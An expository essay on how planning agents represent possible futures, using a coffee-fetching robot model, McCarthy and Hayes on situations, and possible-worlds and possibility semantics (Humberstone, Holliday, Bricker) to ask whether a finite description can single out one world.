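# How planning agents represent possible futures, and why a finite description does not fix a whole world

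## What a planning agent represents

In philosophy, economics and computer science, planning means choosing what to do by predicting what each option would lead to. A planning agent is any system that chooses this way, such as a traveller deciding between two trains, a chess program or a warehouse robot. Its predictions come from a model, an internal representation of how things are and how actions change them. The agent can compare possible futures only through its representations of them, because none of them has happened and at most one will.

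A planning agent's representation of a possible future is always finite. It consists of a limited number of statements, numbers or signals, and it settles only the questions they bear on. Philosophers use the term "possible world" for a complete way everything could be, past and future, in every detail. A planner can literally imagine several possible worlds and pick the best only if a finite representation can single out one world from all the others that resemble it. Otherwise, the planner must be comparing things of some other kind.

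### A robot that fetches coffee

Take an office robot that waits in a ground-floor kitchen and has to bring a cup of coffee to someone upstairs. Its model contains four yes/no variables: whether the coffee is made, whether the robot holds the coffee, whether the robot is at the office, and whether the lift is working. These four make up the model's vocabulary, the full set of terms in which it can describe anything. An answer to each of the four is a model state, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 model states. (Four of the sixteen are nonsense, since in them the robot holds coffee that nobody has made, but no action leads into them from a sensible start.)

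The robot has five actions. For each one, the model specifies a precondition, which must hold before the robot can act, and an effect, which lists the variables that change. The robot can make coffee if it is in the kitchen and there is none yet. It can pick up the coffee if the coffee is made and both are in the kitchen. It can ride the lift from the kitchen to the office if the lift is working, and it can climb the stairs between them whether or not the lift is working. It can hand over the coffee if it is at the office and holding the coffee, after which it no longer holds it. Every action takes one minute except climbing the stairs, which takes four.

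To plan, the robot first describes the present by giving each variable its current value. It then predicts: for any action whose precondition holds, it computes the next model state by changing the variables in the effect and keeping the rest as they were. Repeating this step produces chains of actions and states. The robot compares the chains with its goal, which is to be at the office with the coffee in hand and then hand it over, and among those that succeed it chooses the quickest. If no coffee is made yet and the lift is working, exactly two chains succeed. The one with the lift takes four minutes and the one with the stairs takes seven, so the robot plans to ride. The plan is a path through model states:

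| After this step | Coffee made | Robot holds coffee | Robot at the office | Lift working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no | no | no | yes |
| Make coffee | yes | no | no | yes |
| Pick up | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ride lift | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hand over | yes | no | yes | yes |

The robot would also reach the four values in the last row by making coffee, leaving it in the kitchen and riding up empty-handed. No variable records whether anyone received the coffee, so the goal has to include the act of handing it over as well as a state.

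The table leaves out much else, including how hot the coffee is, whether the cup has a lid, who else is in the lift, whether the person upstairs is at their desk or has gone home, and the weather in Lisbon. "Pick up" stands for a long series of reaching and gripping movements that the plan omits. Some of these missing details could ruin the errand and others could hardly affect it, but the model does not distinguish between them. Each row is compatible with an enormous number of world-states, where a world-state is the complete condition of the world at one instant.

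The example is a smaller version of one in *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's (2023) textbook on artificial intelligence. Their robot delivers mail as well as coffee among four locations, and has 64 states. Under one rule, a robot with coffee still has it at the next step unless it delivers it. As they point out, this implies that the robot cannot drop, drink or lose the coffee, and that nobody can steal it.

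### Forms a represented future can take

Yes/no answers are one format among several, and formats differ in what they can leave unspecified about a future. The simplest is a list in which the designer names every state and records which state follows from each action. For example, action 47 might lead from state 7 to state 94. Poole and Mackworth advise against this because there are usually too many states to list, and a small addition, such as the robot's battery level, forces the designer to redo every entry. Bare names also make regularities hard to see, such as the fact that most actions don't affect whether the customer wants coffee.

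Using variables avoids most of the work of listing states one by one. In *Agent Design Space*, another section of the same book, Poole and Mackworth note that thirty yes/no variables can represent 1,073,741,824 states. The variables describe the same states as the list, only more compactly. The section's smallest example is a thermostat with six states, which combine two conditions of the device (off, heating) with three of the room (cold, comfortable, hot). Poole and Mackworth grant that these states may not fully describe the world, but say they are adequate for deciding what a thermostat should do.

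Logical sentences are more flexible. In *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws*, McCarthy (1963) proposed that a program should reason from statements such as raining(s), which means that it is raining in state s, and from general laws, such as that anyone who is outside when it rains will get wet. One such law covers every person and every occasion. Unlike a model state, a sentence can also leave a fact undecided. For example, "The coffee is in the kitchen or in the robot's hand" assigns no definite value to "robot holds coffee".

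An agent may also represent several possible states at once. Suppose the coffee robot cannot tell from the kitchen whether the lift is working. It can consider a set of two model states that differ only in whether the lift works, and look for a plan that succeeds in both. Climbing the stairs is such a plan, while riding the lift succeeds only in the state where the lift works. Sets of states can express much more than variables left blank. Four yes-or-no variables can each be marked yes, no or open in 3⁴ = 81 ways, but they give 2⁴ = 16 model states and therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets of states.

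Attaching probabilities to the states allows finer comparisons. Suppose the robot would lose one minute trying a broken lift before it turned to the stairs. Trying the lift first then takes four minutes if the lift works and eight if it does not. If the lift works with probability *p*, the expected time is 4*p* + 8(1 − *p*), which is less than the seven minutes the stairs take whenever *p* is above one quarter. Probability handles uncertainty about the value of a variable in the model well, but it cannot supply a variable that the model lacks. None of the sixteen model states includes the temperature of the coffee, however the robot assigns probabilities to them.

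Many recent systems learn from data how to represent futures, so a represented future may be a string of numbers that no engineer chose. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) sorts these systems by whether they predict images, compact learned features, or structured descriptions in terms of objects, relations and symbols. In *Planning in 8 Tokens*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) built a planner that represents images very compactly. Like the coffee robot, it encodes the current camera image, predicts where each candidate sequence of actions would lead, measures how far each predicted result is from an image of the goal, and selects the sequence that comes closest. But it stores each image in eight tokens of 16 bits, or 128 bits in all, while a raw colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million. Vast numbers of different images therefore share each code. When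 someone wants to see a predicted scene, a separate part of the system fills in textures and lighting that fit the code but were not in the plan.

"World" has a narrower sense in this literature than in philosophy. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, define a world as the set of entities relevant to a task, including the robot. For a robot that clears a table, these include the dishes, the rag, the table and the household around them. Even an excellent model of a world in this sense can fall far short of describing a possible world.

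### McCarthy and Hayes on complete states

Early work on planning already distinguished the world from a planner's description of it. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving that a strategy achieves its goal. Their theory centers on the complete state of the universe at an instant, which they called a "situation". Later philosophers used that word for limited parts of a world, so "world-state" is the safer name. McCarthy and Hayes added that the universe is too large for complete description, so "we shall only give facts about situations". Their notation has a symbol *s* for a whole world-state and an expression, result(*p*, *σ*, *s*), for the world-state that results when person *p* carries out strategy *σ* in *s*, but no way to write out either one in full. They also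 assumed that the laws of motion determine all later world-states from a given one, though they admitted in a footnote that this is hard to reconcile with quantum mechanics.

They distinguish three kinds of adequacy for a representation, and the example of a gas shows why one kind is not enough. Physicists think of a gas as a very large number of particles, and its state at an instant consists of the position, velocity and excitation of each particle. From that picture, physicists derive the gas's thermal, electrical and optical properties. Yet nobody ever determines the position of even a single molecule, and people know a particular sample only by its pressure, temperature and similar properties.

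The particle picture is *metaphysically adequate* because the world could have that form without contradicting the facts of interest. A representation is *epistemologically adequate* if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. The particle picture is not, since a list of particle positions doesn't help anyone record that John is at home or that dogs chase cats. The third kind, *heuristic adequacy*, requires that the language can also express the reasoning used to solve the problem. McCarthy and Hayes proposed this third kind tentatively and did little with it.

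People present the same difficulty as gases. McCarthy and Hayes were willing to treat a person, for theoretical purposes, as a machine with a fixed set of internal states. To represent what someone knows, such a machine might need 2 to the power of 10¹⁰ states, a number about three billion digits long. Their most serious objection to using this picture for particular cases, however, was that we never know a person well enough to list those states. McCarthy made the same point nearly three decades later in *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?* (1996), where he argued that a robot's language has to express what is actually known, so that the robot can work out the expected consequences of the actions it is considering. The coffee robot's four variables do well by this standard, but they are inadequate as an account of what the world is like once spilled coffee matters.

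Unlike the gas example, planning requires describing states that never occur. McCarthy and Hayes imagine a Mr Smith, who has been offered $250 for his car and is not going to accept. To see why he should refuse, he has to consider the state that would result if he sold, which they say is "not completely defined". Nothing determines Smith's frame of mind after a sale he has no inclination to make, so nothing determines how quickly he would walk back to his office. His description of that state still contains enough about the sale for him to decide against it.

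The example is persuasive as an account of choice. Smith needs to know that he would have $250 and no car, but his walking speed doesn't affect whether that is a good bargain. His decision is safe as long as no answer to the open questions would reverse the comparison, except in far-fetched cases. The example meets this substantial condition easily because McCarthy and Hayes chose trivial questions to leave open. If they had left open whether the car was about to break down, $250 might have seemed a generous price.

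The case also fits poorly with their own definition of a situation as a complete state of the universe, since it is strange for a complete state to be incompletely defined. Perhaps one complete state would have followed the sale, and Smith cannot say which. Or perhaps "the state in which Smith sells" covers many complete states, some with fast walks and some with slow ones, and there is no fact about which one he is considering. The remark that his state of mind is "not determined" suggests the second reading.

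*Rich and poor entities* (2008), a short unsigned text that circulates online, considers a coming trip to Japan. The text is probably McCarthy's, since a draft by McCarthy (1988) has a section under the same heading. As a plan, the trip is a "poor" entity, with limited detail and not yet even a particular flight. As an event, it is "rich", because one can ask endless questions about it, such as whether the plane will leave on time or what exactly the traveller will eat on board. Planning requires reasoning about both the plan and the event, and about how they are related. Possible worlds are also rich, and the author remarks that one "only describes classes of possible worlds".

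### Two readings of the claim

That remark has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker one is that the descriptions actual planners have never fix a single world. The examples of the coffee robot, Mr Smith and the physicist with a sample of gas support this. Refuting it would require an agent whose description left no question open, and there is no known candidate.

On the stronger reading, no finite description, whatever its length or vocabulary, could fix a single world. McCarthy's reasons do not establish this. In 1969 he and Hayes appealed to the size of the universe, but a universe too large for anyone to describe might still be finite, and then some finite list would describe it completely, even if nobody could ever write it. In 1963 McCarthy had argued that a situation cannot be completely described because it is a complete state of affairs. This does not follow either, because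 if a world could contain very little, a short description might be enough to give its complete state.

If only the weaker reading is true, better sensors and larger memories bring a plan ever closer to describing a single world. If the stronger reading is true, added detail never gets it there, and a theory that says agents choose among single worlds is wrong about every planner anyone could build.

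## Complete worlds and partial possibilities

A possible world is complete, unlike anything a planner can write down. In any world where the coffee robot takes the lift, the coffee also has an exact temperature, and it is either raining in Lisbon or not. *Possible Worlds*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces the idea with Anne, who is working at her desk. Her situation is part of a larger one that includes the whole house, which is part of still larger ones that include the neighbourhood, the city and eventually the galaxy. If this series has a limit, a situation that includes all the others, that limit is the actual world. If things had gone differently, there would still have been a single situation that included everything.

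Philosophers took up the idea widely in the 1960s, when logicians used it to give exact meanings to "necessarily" and "possibly". "Necessarily A" is true if A is true in every possible world, and "possibly A" is true if A is true in at least one. These definitions require every sentence to be either true or false in each world, but they leave open what a world is and what makes it complete.

### What makes a world complete

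David Lewis held that other possible worlds are universes as real as ours. On his account, all the parts of a world are related to one another in space or time, and none are related in these ways to anything outside it. Our world therefore includes everything at any distance, past or future. Such a world is complete because of its extent and because it is a concrete thing, so a cup in another universe has a temperature whether or not anyone describes it.

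Alvin Plantinga and Robert Adams instead defined completeness logically. Plantinga used states of affairs, which are abstract conditions that things could be in. For example, the dog Algol's being John's pet is a state of affairs that includes Algol's being someone's pet and precludes there being no pets. A possible world is a state of affairs that could obtain and that includes or precludes every other one. Adams's version is a "world-story", a set of propositions that contains one member of every contradictory pair and whose members could all be true together.

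Rudolf Carnap's state descriptions, from the 1940s, are complete only relative to a language. For each of the language's simplest sentences, a state description contains either that sentence or its negation. The coffee robot's sixteen model states are the state descriptions of a language with four simple sentences, and none of them specifies a whole world. Philosophers who identify worlds with sets of sentences therefore need a far richer language, with enough sentences to express every possible difference between worlds.

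Robert Stalnaker began from the everyday belief that there are many ways things might have been. Lewis had argued that anyone who believes this already believes in possible worlds. In *Possible Worlds*, Stalnaker (1976) replied that a way things might have been is a property that a universe could have, and that someone can accept many such properties without accepting any further universes. *Sider/Bennett Modality Seminar Spring 2014* (Sider and Bennett, 2014) describes Stalnaker's worlds as the smallest cells into which propositions divide "logical space", the whole range of ways things could be. In the robot's case, "the lift is working" divides the sixteen model states into two groups of eight. Adding "the coffee is made" gives four groups of four. All four variables together give sixteen cells with one state in each, and the vocabulary has no other variables to divide them further.

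Nothing guarantees that a division of everything would also stop. Adams thought it very plausible that anything possible is possible only as part of some completely determinate world, but Stalnaker pointed out that Adams's theory simply postulates this. To the theory, which already included that postulate, Stalnaker added two assumptions: that necessarily equivalent propositions are identical, and that for any set of propositions there is a further proposition that is true exactly when all of them are. With these additions, the theory of world-stories and the theory of worlds are the same theory.

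### Situations and scenarios

In the 1980s, Jon Barwise and John Perry developed a theory of meaning based on situations, which are limited parts of a world. The situation in Anne's office contains Anne, her computer and the music, but it does not determine whether her neighbour is mowing the lawn. It does not even make it true that the neighbour either is or is not mowing, because nothing in the office has anything to do with the neighbour. This makes situations useful for understanding reports of what people see. If Anne sees her husband pick up the phone, it does not follow that she sees him pick up the phone and the neighbour either mow or not mow.

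Nicholas Rescher's "schemata and scenarios" are also incomplete, but because they are general. "A robot climbs some stairs with a cup of coffee" fits many different episodes and is not a part of any one of them. A plan made in advance is like a recipe, which fits any number of cakes, rather than a slice of a particular cake, because there is not yet an event for the plan to be part of.

Rescher (1999), in *How many possible worlds are there?*, argued that scenarios are the most anyone can have when thinking about what is not actual. The argument runs as follows:

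1. To identify a particular thing, a person must either confront it directly, for instance by pointing at it, or describe it in a way that fits nothing else.
2. Nobody can directly confront an unrealised world.
3. So anyone who identifies an unrealised world must do it by description alone.
4. Every description that people can actually give stays general, so it never fits just one unrealised world.
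5. So nobody can identify an unrealised world.

Rescher still allowed some talk of possibilities. In his view, people can consider the possibility *that* a robot climbs the stairs, but not a particular unrealised world or a particular robot that nobody ever built.

Premise 2 is safe on all the accounts above. Lewis's universes have no effect on one another, so no signal could pass between them, and nobody can point at an abstract state of affairs. Premise 1 is more doubtful, because a description can refer to something the speaker can point at. "The world just like this one, except that the robot takes the stairs" starts from the actual world. But the robot could take the stairs with a different wheel or foot first, arrive at a different moment or pass different people. Unless "just like this one" settles all these details, the phrase fits many worlds. "The world that will turn out to be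 actual" fits exactly one world but gives the robot no information about it. Choosing also requires thinking about options the robot will not take.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4. Rescher defends it on the ground that describing a nonexistent thing in full detail is impracticable, but this supports only the weaker claim that actual planners never manage it. Showing that no finite description could succeed needs a separate proof. The conclusion is also about identifying worlds, and it leaves open whether they exist. Nobody can single out a particular grain of sand in a distant galaxy, yet there are presumably plenty of them. Identification is what matters for an account of planning, though, because an agent can hardly compare two worlds if it cannot tell either of them from similar worlds.

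### Humberstone's regions

If people never get as far as picking out a single world, logic might start instead from the less specific possibilities they do pick out. *From Worlds to Possibilities* (Humberstone, 1981) showed how. The paper begins from M. K. Davies's objection to Lewis's appeal to ordinary belief. The single sentence "I might have had straight hair" gives a way things might have been different, but Lewis needed a way *everything* might have been. Humberstone held that imagining, storytelling and supposing always present a region of logical space, never a point, and called these regions possibilities.

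Humberstone's example is the sentence "Harriet crossed the equator on January 1, 1980", which leaves open the exact time of the crossing, the colour of Harriet's scarf and what was going on in Tokyo. Leaving details open is different from being vague. Saying that she crossed "in the late afternoon" would be vague, because there would be borderline cases, such as a crossing at four o'clock. The original sentence picks out a precise region of possibilities, which includes crossings with scarves of every colour.

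Humberstone compared worlds with instants of time. Some philosophers hold that only stretches of time are real, and that a stretch can always be divided into shorter ones without ever reaching an instant. Someone might likewise hold that a possibility can always be specified further without ever reaching a world. Humberstone distinguished a weaker proposal, which allows possibilities to leave questions open, from a stronger one, which requires every possibility to do so. The paper develops the weaker proposal, so its models may contain complete worlds but do not have to.

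A model consists of a set of possibilities, a relation of refinement between them, and an assignment of truth values to basic sentences. "Y refines X" means that Y keeps everything X settles and may settle more. Every possibility refines itself, and a refinement of a refinement of X also refines X. A possibility may make a basic sentence true, make it false or leave it open, subject to two conditions. *Persistence* requires that if X settles a basic sentence, every refinement of X settles it the same way. *Refinability* requires that if X leaves a basic sentence open, some refinement of X makes it true and another makes it false.

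Truth for more complicated sentences then works like this:

- "A and B" is true at X if A is true at X and B is true at X.
- "Not-A" is true at X if no refinement of X makes A true.
- "A or B" is true at X if every refinement of X has a further refinement that makes A true or makes B true.

A sentence is false at X if its negation is true there. Humberstone derived the rule for "or" by treating "A or B" as short for "not both not-A and not-B".

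### Stairs or lift

Suppose the coffee robot is going up to the office, and the only ways up are the stairs and the lift. Let X be the possibility that it takes exactly one of them, without specifying which. X has a refinement Y in which the robot takes the stairs and a refinement Z in which it takes the lift.

| Possibility | "Stairs" | "Lift" | "Stairs or lift" | "Stairs and lift" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
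| X: the robot goes up | open | open | true | false |
| Y: it takes the stairs | true | false | true | false |
| Z: it takes the lift | false | true | true | false |

At X, "stairs" is not true, because X does not settle the route. "Not stairs" is not true either, because Y refines X and makes "stairs" true. But "stairs or lift" is true at X, because no matter which details someone fills in first, they can add more until one of the two routes is settled. Y and Z are not complete worlds, since each leaves open whether the robot meets anyone on the way. Settling that question refines them further without changing the route.

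Simpler rules for "not" and "or" would give bad results. If "not stairs" were true wherever "stairs" failed to be true, it would be true at X and then become false at Y, although Y only adds detail to X. If "stairs or lift" were true only where one of the two was already true, it would not be true at X, and the robot could not plan to go upstairs without first choosing a route.

Humberstone warned against treating "open" as a third truth value. In a logic with three values, the values of A and B determine the value of "A or B". At X, "stairs", "lift" and "the cup has a lid" are all open. Yet "stairs or lift" is true at X, while "stairs or the cup has a lid" is open, because the robot might take the lift with an uncovered cup.

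The robot's original model has the same structure if its variables can be left open, since giving an open variable a value refines the possibility. Refinement in that model does end, at the sixteen model states, which are complete relative to the robot's vocabulary.

### Why classical logic survives

Humberstone's models can leave a sentence unsettled, but because of refinability they still allow the classical step from "not-not-A" to A. Intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians adopt because they accept a statement only when there is a proof of it, has the same rule for negation but does not allow this step.

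Without refinability, the inference from not-not-A to A can fail. If X leaves A open and has only one other refinement, where A is true, then no refinement of X makes not-A true. So not-not-A is true at X, even though A is still open there. Refinability rules out this structure because it requires that whenever X leaves A open, some refinement of X makes A false.

Humberstone proved that this holds for complex sentences as well as basic ones, so whenever a sentence A is not true at X, some refinement of X makes not-A true. It follows that A is true wherever not-not-A is true. If not-not-A were true at X but A were not, some refinement of X would make not-A true. This contradicts the truth of not-not-A at X, which requires that no refinement of X make not-A true. Humberstone went on to show that an argument preserves truth at every possibility if and only if it is classically valid.

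The result also shows that a possibility can make something true that the agent has not noticed. Suppose X settles that the robot goes up while the lift is broken. The robot then takes the stairs in every way of filling in X, so refinability requires that X already makes "the robot takes the stairs" true, even if nobody has drawn that conclusion.

Necessity can also be defined without complete worlds. Humberstone added a relation to the models that specifies which possibilities are relevant from which, and recovered the standard systems of modal logic. The simplest version, which yields the widely used system S5, starts with a possibility that settles nothing beyond what must be so. A sentence is necessary if it is true at that possibility, and possible if it is true at one or more possibilities.

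Humberstone also applied the idea to belief. Philosophers object that there is no such thing as "the world as she believes it to be", because someone can believe that the robot will take the stairs or the lift without having a belief about which. There can still be a single possibility at which exactly the things she believes are true, provided that her beliefs are consistent and include whatever follows from them. A plan's content could also be a possibility of this kind. It must be possible to add detail on any open question, but nobody has to supply all of it.

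### Holliday's structures without worlds

In *Possibility Semantics*, Holliday (2021) derives similar rules from the principle that a possibility settles A as true exactly when no refinement of it settles A as false, and settles A as false exactly when no refinement of it settles A as true. Holliday then defines a world as a possibility whose only refinement is itself, which makes whether a given structure contains any worlds a precise question.

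One of Holliday's examples contains no complete worlds. It starts with a possibility that settles no questions. This possibility has two refinements, one in which the answer to the first question is yes and one in which it is no. Each of these has two refinements that settle the second question, and so on without end. Every possibility in the resulting tree settles only finitely many questions and has further refinements. Classical logic still holds throughout. The propositions in this structure also satisfy the two assumptions that Stalnaker added to Adams's theory, so those assumptions are not enough to produce worlds. Worlds have to come from the postulate that every possibility belongs to one.

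Other structures do contain worlds. Holliday shows that if every possibility has some world among its refinements, the propositions correspond exactly to sets of worlds, and the two approaches agree. Every finite structure meets this condition, because refinement has to stop somewhere. The coffee robot's own model is finite, so a theory of it can use either approach. The approaches differ only where refinement can continue forever, as it might in the real office.

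*Possibility Frames and Forcing for Modal Logic* (Holliday 2025) compares the two approaches across modal logic as a whole. Structures of possibilities can characterise many modal logics that the standard structures of worlds cannot, as many as there are real numbers. Possibilities are therefore the more general tool, although ordinary planning hardly calls for the extra logics. More relevant here is the paper's result about Sahlqvist logics, a large family whose axioms can include such familiar principles as "whatever is necessary is true" and "whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary". For every consistent logic in this family, there are structures without a single world that validate exactly its theorems. Accepting all the usual principles about necessity and possibility therefore does not commit someone to the existence of complete worlds.

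Possibilities also require weaker mathematical assumptions than complete worlds do. To obtain worlds from an arbitrary system of propositions, a mathematician has to extend consistent collections of propositions until they settle every proposition in the system, which may take infinitely many arbitrary decisions. The usual proof that such extensions exist relies on a principle related to the axiom of choice and gives no method for constructing them. Holliday's representation of the same propositions by possibilities does not need that principle.

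### Whether complete worlds are a harmless idealisation

A defender of complete worlds can accept all this and still find them convenient, because treating a partial possibility as a set of complete worlds, one for each way of filling in the details, simplifies the rules for "not" and "or". Humberstone conceded that anyone who understands regions (partial possibilities) is easily persuaded to accept points (complete worlds), since most people are comfortable with the idea of a possibility specified in every respect.

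Berto (2017), in *Impossible Worlds and the Logic of Imagination*, treats imagination in this way. Someone who imagines European leaders debating in Brussels does not imagine every brick in the city, but still takes Brussels to have a definite number of bricks, either even or odd. Berto represents what they imagine by many worlds, some with an even number of bricks and others with an odd number. "Even or odd" is true in all of them, but neither "even" nor "odd" is. A partial possibility gives the same result, as it did for the stairs and the lift, so the example is not evidence that anyone's thought involves complete worlds.

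Berto's paper also raises a problem for both approaches. Someone who imagines Sherlock Holmes in England does not thereby imagine that either Holmes is in England or Watson is a jellyfish, although this follows logically. Berto handles such cases by adding "impossible worlds", where the laws of logic can fail. In Humberstone's possibilities, every logical consequence of a true sentence is also true. They are therefore better suited to describing what a plan commits an agent to than what the agent explicitly represents.

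Giving up worlds altogether can also cause problems. Suppose someone tosses a coin forever, and the questions in Holliday's tree are whether each toss lands heads. No possibility in the tree makes "every toss lands heads" true, since each settles only finitely many tosses and has a refinement in which some toss lands tails. By the rule for negation, "not every toss lands heads" is then true at every possibility, so an endless run of heads counts as impossible. The same is true of every other complete sequence of results, although an endless series of tosses would surely have to produce one of them.

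Someone who rejects worlds can avoid this by adding possibilities that settle every toss but leave other matters open, such as the weather or the colour of the coin. If there are always further details to settle, there are still no worlds, but an endless run of heads is possible. The stronger of Humberstone's proposals is therefore best read as the claim that no possibility settles every question, which still allows a possibility to settle infinitely many.

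Whether the idealisation does harm depends on how a theorist uses it. A theorist can describe the robot's plan as a set of worlds without distortion if the theory depends only on what is true in all of them. A theorist who says that the robot ranks individual worlds in the set, or aims at one of them, credits it with attitudes to things it cannot tell apart. Humberstone noted that outcomes in probability theory need not be complete worlds either, and referred to the statistician Leonard Savage's "small worlds", the coarse states that people use in making a decision.

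### Whether the actual world is complete

Someone who gives up all other complete worlds may still want to keep the actual one. If Harriet wore a scarf, for example, it had a definite colour. In *Conceivability*, Rescher contrasts reality with true statements, which can be approximate. It can be true that a table is roughly 32 inches wide, but the table itself must have an exact width. Humberstone anticipated this objection and left it undecided. The models allow some possibilities to be complete and do not mark any possibility as the actual one, so they are compatible with the actual world being complete or incomplete.

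Suppose the actual world is complete. Things would plausibly have been just as definite if they had gone differently, but it does not follow that unrealised worlds are complete too. McCarthy and Hayes's Mr Smith, who is not going to sell his car, would have walked back to his office at some definite speed if he had sold it, but there need not be a particular speed at which he would have walked. Similarly, "stairs or lift" can be true at a possibility where neither "stairs" nor "lift" is true. Humberstone remarked that a philosopher who thinks only real things are fully determinate has a reason to accept unrealised possibilities while rejecting unrealised worlds.

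A description of an action does not pick out one complete future even if, as McCarthy and Hayes assumed, the laws of nature and the complete present state fix everything that follows. In such a deterministic world, the present state already fixes which action the robot will take. If the robot is in fact going to take the lift, supposing that it takes the stairs requires supposing that something in the present or the past was different, or that the laws were. "The robot takes the stairs" does not specify which of these differs, or by how much. It also leaves open exactly how the robot climbs, and under deterministic laws different movements on the stairs would lead to different futures.

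## Can a finite description single out one world?

Rescher's argument that nobody can describe an unrealised world in full detail rested on practical limits. It left open whether some finite description, perhaps a very long one in an ideal vocabulary, could fit exactly one world. Philosophers and scientists have given four kinds of reason for thinking that none could: the independence of facts from one another, the number of possible worlds, the gap between some facts and all the facts, and the position of a describer who is part of the world.

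By the standard Bricker sets in *Reducing Possible Worlds to Language* (1987), a complete description of a world is true at that world and perhaps at worlds indiscernible from it, but at no others.

### Independent facts

Suppose a language has infinitely many basic sentences, such as "the cup has a lid" and "it is raining in Lisbon". Suppose also that they are independent, which means that every combination of true and false among them is possible. Then:

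1. A finite description combines finitely many basic sentences by means of "and", "or" and "not".
2. It therefore omits some basic sentence *p*.
3. If the description is consistent, at least one assignment of true and false to the basic sentences makes it true. Reversing the value of *p* alone keeps it true, since *p* does not occur in it.
4. The description is therefore compatible with *p* and with not-*p*, so it fits more than one world.

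The coffee robot's model shows the effect on a small scale. Its four variables give 16 states. Adding a variable for whether the cup has a lid makes 32, and adding another for whether the lift is crowded makes 64. Each of the original 16 states seemed complete, but now covers four of the new ones. With ten added variables instead of two, there are 16,384 states, and each original state covers 1,024 of them.

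Logicians describe this pattern with Boolean algebras. A Boolean algebra of propositions contains the negation of each member and the "and" and "or" of any two. An atom is a consistent member that no other member can make more specific. Adding another member to it either changes nothing or produces a contradiction. The robot's algebra has sixteen atoms, one for each model state. In an *atomless* algebra, which has no atoms, every consistent member has a stronger consistent member. *Worlds and Propositions* (Bricker 1983) explains why infinitely many basic sentences produce an atomless algebra. The basic sentences are independent, and every other sentence is a finite combination of them, so adding a basic sentence that a consistent sentence omits makes it stronger and keeps it consistent.

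Bricker also warned against drawing conclusions about reality from this, saying there is "no easy route to metaphysics" from logic. Propositions, the contents that sentences express, may be organised differently from sentences. There are also more of them. For every set of whole numbers there is a proposition that the number of hairs on Bricker's head belongs to that set, and no ordinary language has enough sentences to express them all. Logically independent sentences may also be connected in fact, as "the gas is hot" and "its molecules are moving fast" are. To prove that reality has no atoms, someone would first have to show that its basic facts are independent and that their finite combinations exhaust what could be the case.

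Even within language, the argument fails once a description can use the word "every". If someone tosses a coin forever, "every toss lands heads" settles infinitely many independent questions in four words. A short theory can even settle every question in its vocabulary about an infinite structure. For example, a few axioms can state that the points on a line are ordered, that there is always another point between any two, and that there is no first or last point. These axioms settle every question that can be expressed with the word "before" and elementary logic. But they do not single out one structure, because they are true of both the fractions and the real numbers. The fractions have gaps, such as where the square root of 2 would be, and the real numbers have none. Stating this difference requires talking about whole sets of points, which the theory's vocabulary does not allow.

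Whether a finite description can single out a world depends on the world. A list could in principle cover a world with finitely many independent features. But if the exact temperature of a cup of coffee has infinitely many decimal places, a finite description can settle every digit only if the digits follow a rule that the description can include.

Even if we add detail to a description forever, it may not describe any world. Bricker considered the statements that the number of molecules in the universe is finite and greater than 1, finite and greater than 2, and so on. Any finite number of these statements can be true together, but there is no world in which all of them are true.

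### More worlds than descriptions

A finite description is a string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Someone could list all such strings in order of length, so there are only countably many, which means as many as there are whole numbers. There seem to be far more worlds than that. Bricker imagined a world that contains only a solid cube of uniform matter, which never changes. The cube might have lacked a corner or had holes. For any set of the cube's points, the world might have contained the matter at just those points. The cube has as many points as there are real numbers, which is more than countably many, and it has even more sets of points. Some philosophers would count two of these worlds as one if their matter has the same shape and size. Bricker showed that this does not reduce the total, because too few of the worlds have matter of the same shape and size.

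Most worlds therefore have no finite description, but some may. The world with the whole cube may well have one: "a cube of this kind of matter with edges one metre long, in Euclidean space, unchanged for all time, and nothing else". If worlds differ only in their qualities, a description like this is complete.

Even the step from counting to "most" needs care. According to a familiar argument, some real numbers cannot be defined, because there are uncountably many real numbers but only countably many definitions. Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz (2011), in *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory*, call this the math-tea argument and accept it for any fixed structure and a countable language. No real number can be defined from the order of the real numbers alone, because shifting the whole line preserves the order but moves every number. If addition and multiplication are also available, exactly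 the algebraic numbers can be defined. These are the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, such as the square root of 2, and there are only countably many of them.

The argument fails when definitions may refer to the whole universe of sets. Counting the definable numbers requires matching each one with its definition, but no formula of set theory expresses "*x* is the thing that this formula defines", because, as Alfred Tarski proved, set theory cannot define truth for its own sentences. Hamkins and colleagues show that if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they have models in which every set, including every real number, has its own definition. Such a model has only countably many members, but the real numbers are uncountable inside it because it does not contain the list that would match them with the whole numbers. Hamkins (2022), in *Every countable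 model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end extension*, concludes that nobody can give the math-tea argument as an ordinary proof in set theory, because the proof would also have to work in these models, where its conclusion is false.

This result does little to help planners. A planner's vocabulary is fixed, and an outside observer can match its descriptions to what they describe, so the ordinary counting argument still applies. The result is a bigger problem for anyone who claims that some worlds cannot be described in any language.

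Bricker's main conclusion was that descriptions fail to single out worlds because of their limited vocabulary, whereas counting suggests that the problem is their length. Bricker allowed descriptions to be infinitely long. An infinite formula can pick out any real number as the smallest one greater than every fraction in an infinite list. Formulas like this can name coordinates, so every cube world can have its own description, which specifies exactly where there is matter. But suppose there could be two kinds of matter, *p*-matter and *n*-matter, and the only difference is that matter repels its own kind and attracts the other. A world with only a cube of *p*-matter would then be different from a world with only a cube of *n*-matter. Nobody can state which is which, however long the description, because neither kind exists in our world to be pointed at and both have all the same qualities.

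*The Ersatz Pluriverse* (Sider, 2002) discusses a similar case, in which two non-actual kinds of matter exchange roles. In one world the first kind attracts charged particles and the second repels them, and in another the roles are reversed. Even a language in which every actual thing serves as its own name has no names for these kinds. Sider's solution is to describe all the worlds together in a single enormous sentence. That sentence can state that two worlds differ by such an exchange, but it does not give a description that fits only one of them. Both examples depend on disputed metaphysics. Sider notes that some philosophers think a property could not have had a different role in the laws of nature, which would make such an exchange impossible.

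### "And that is all"

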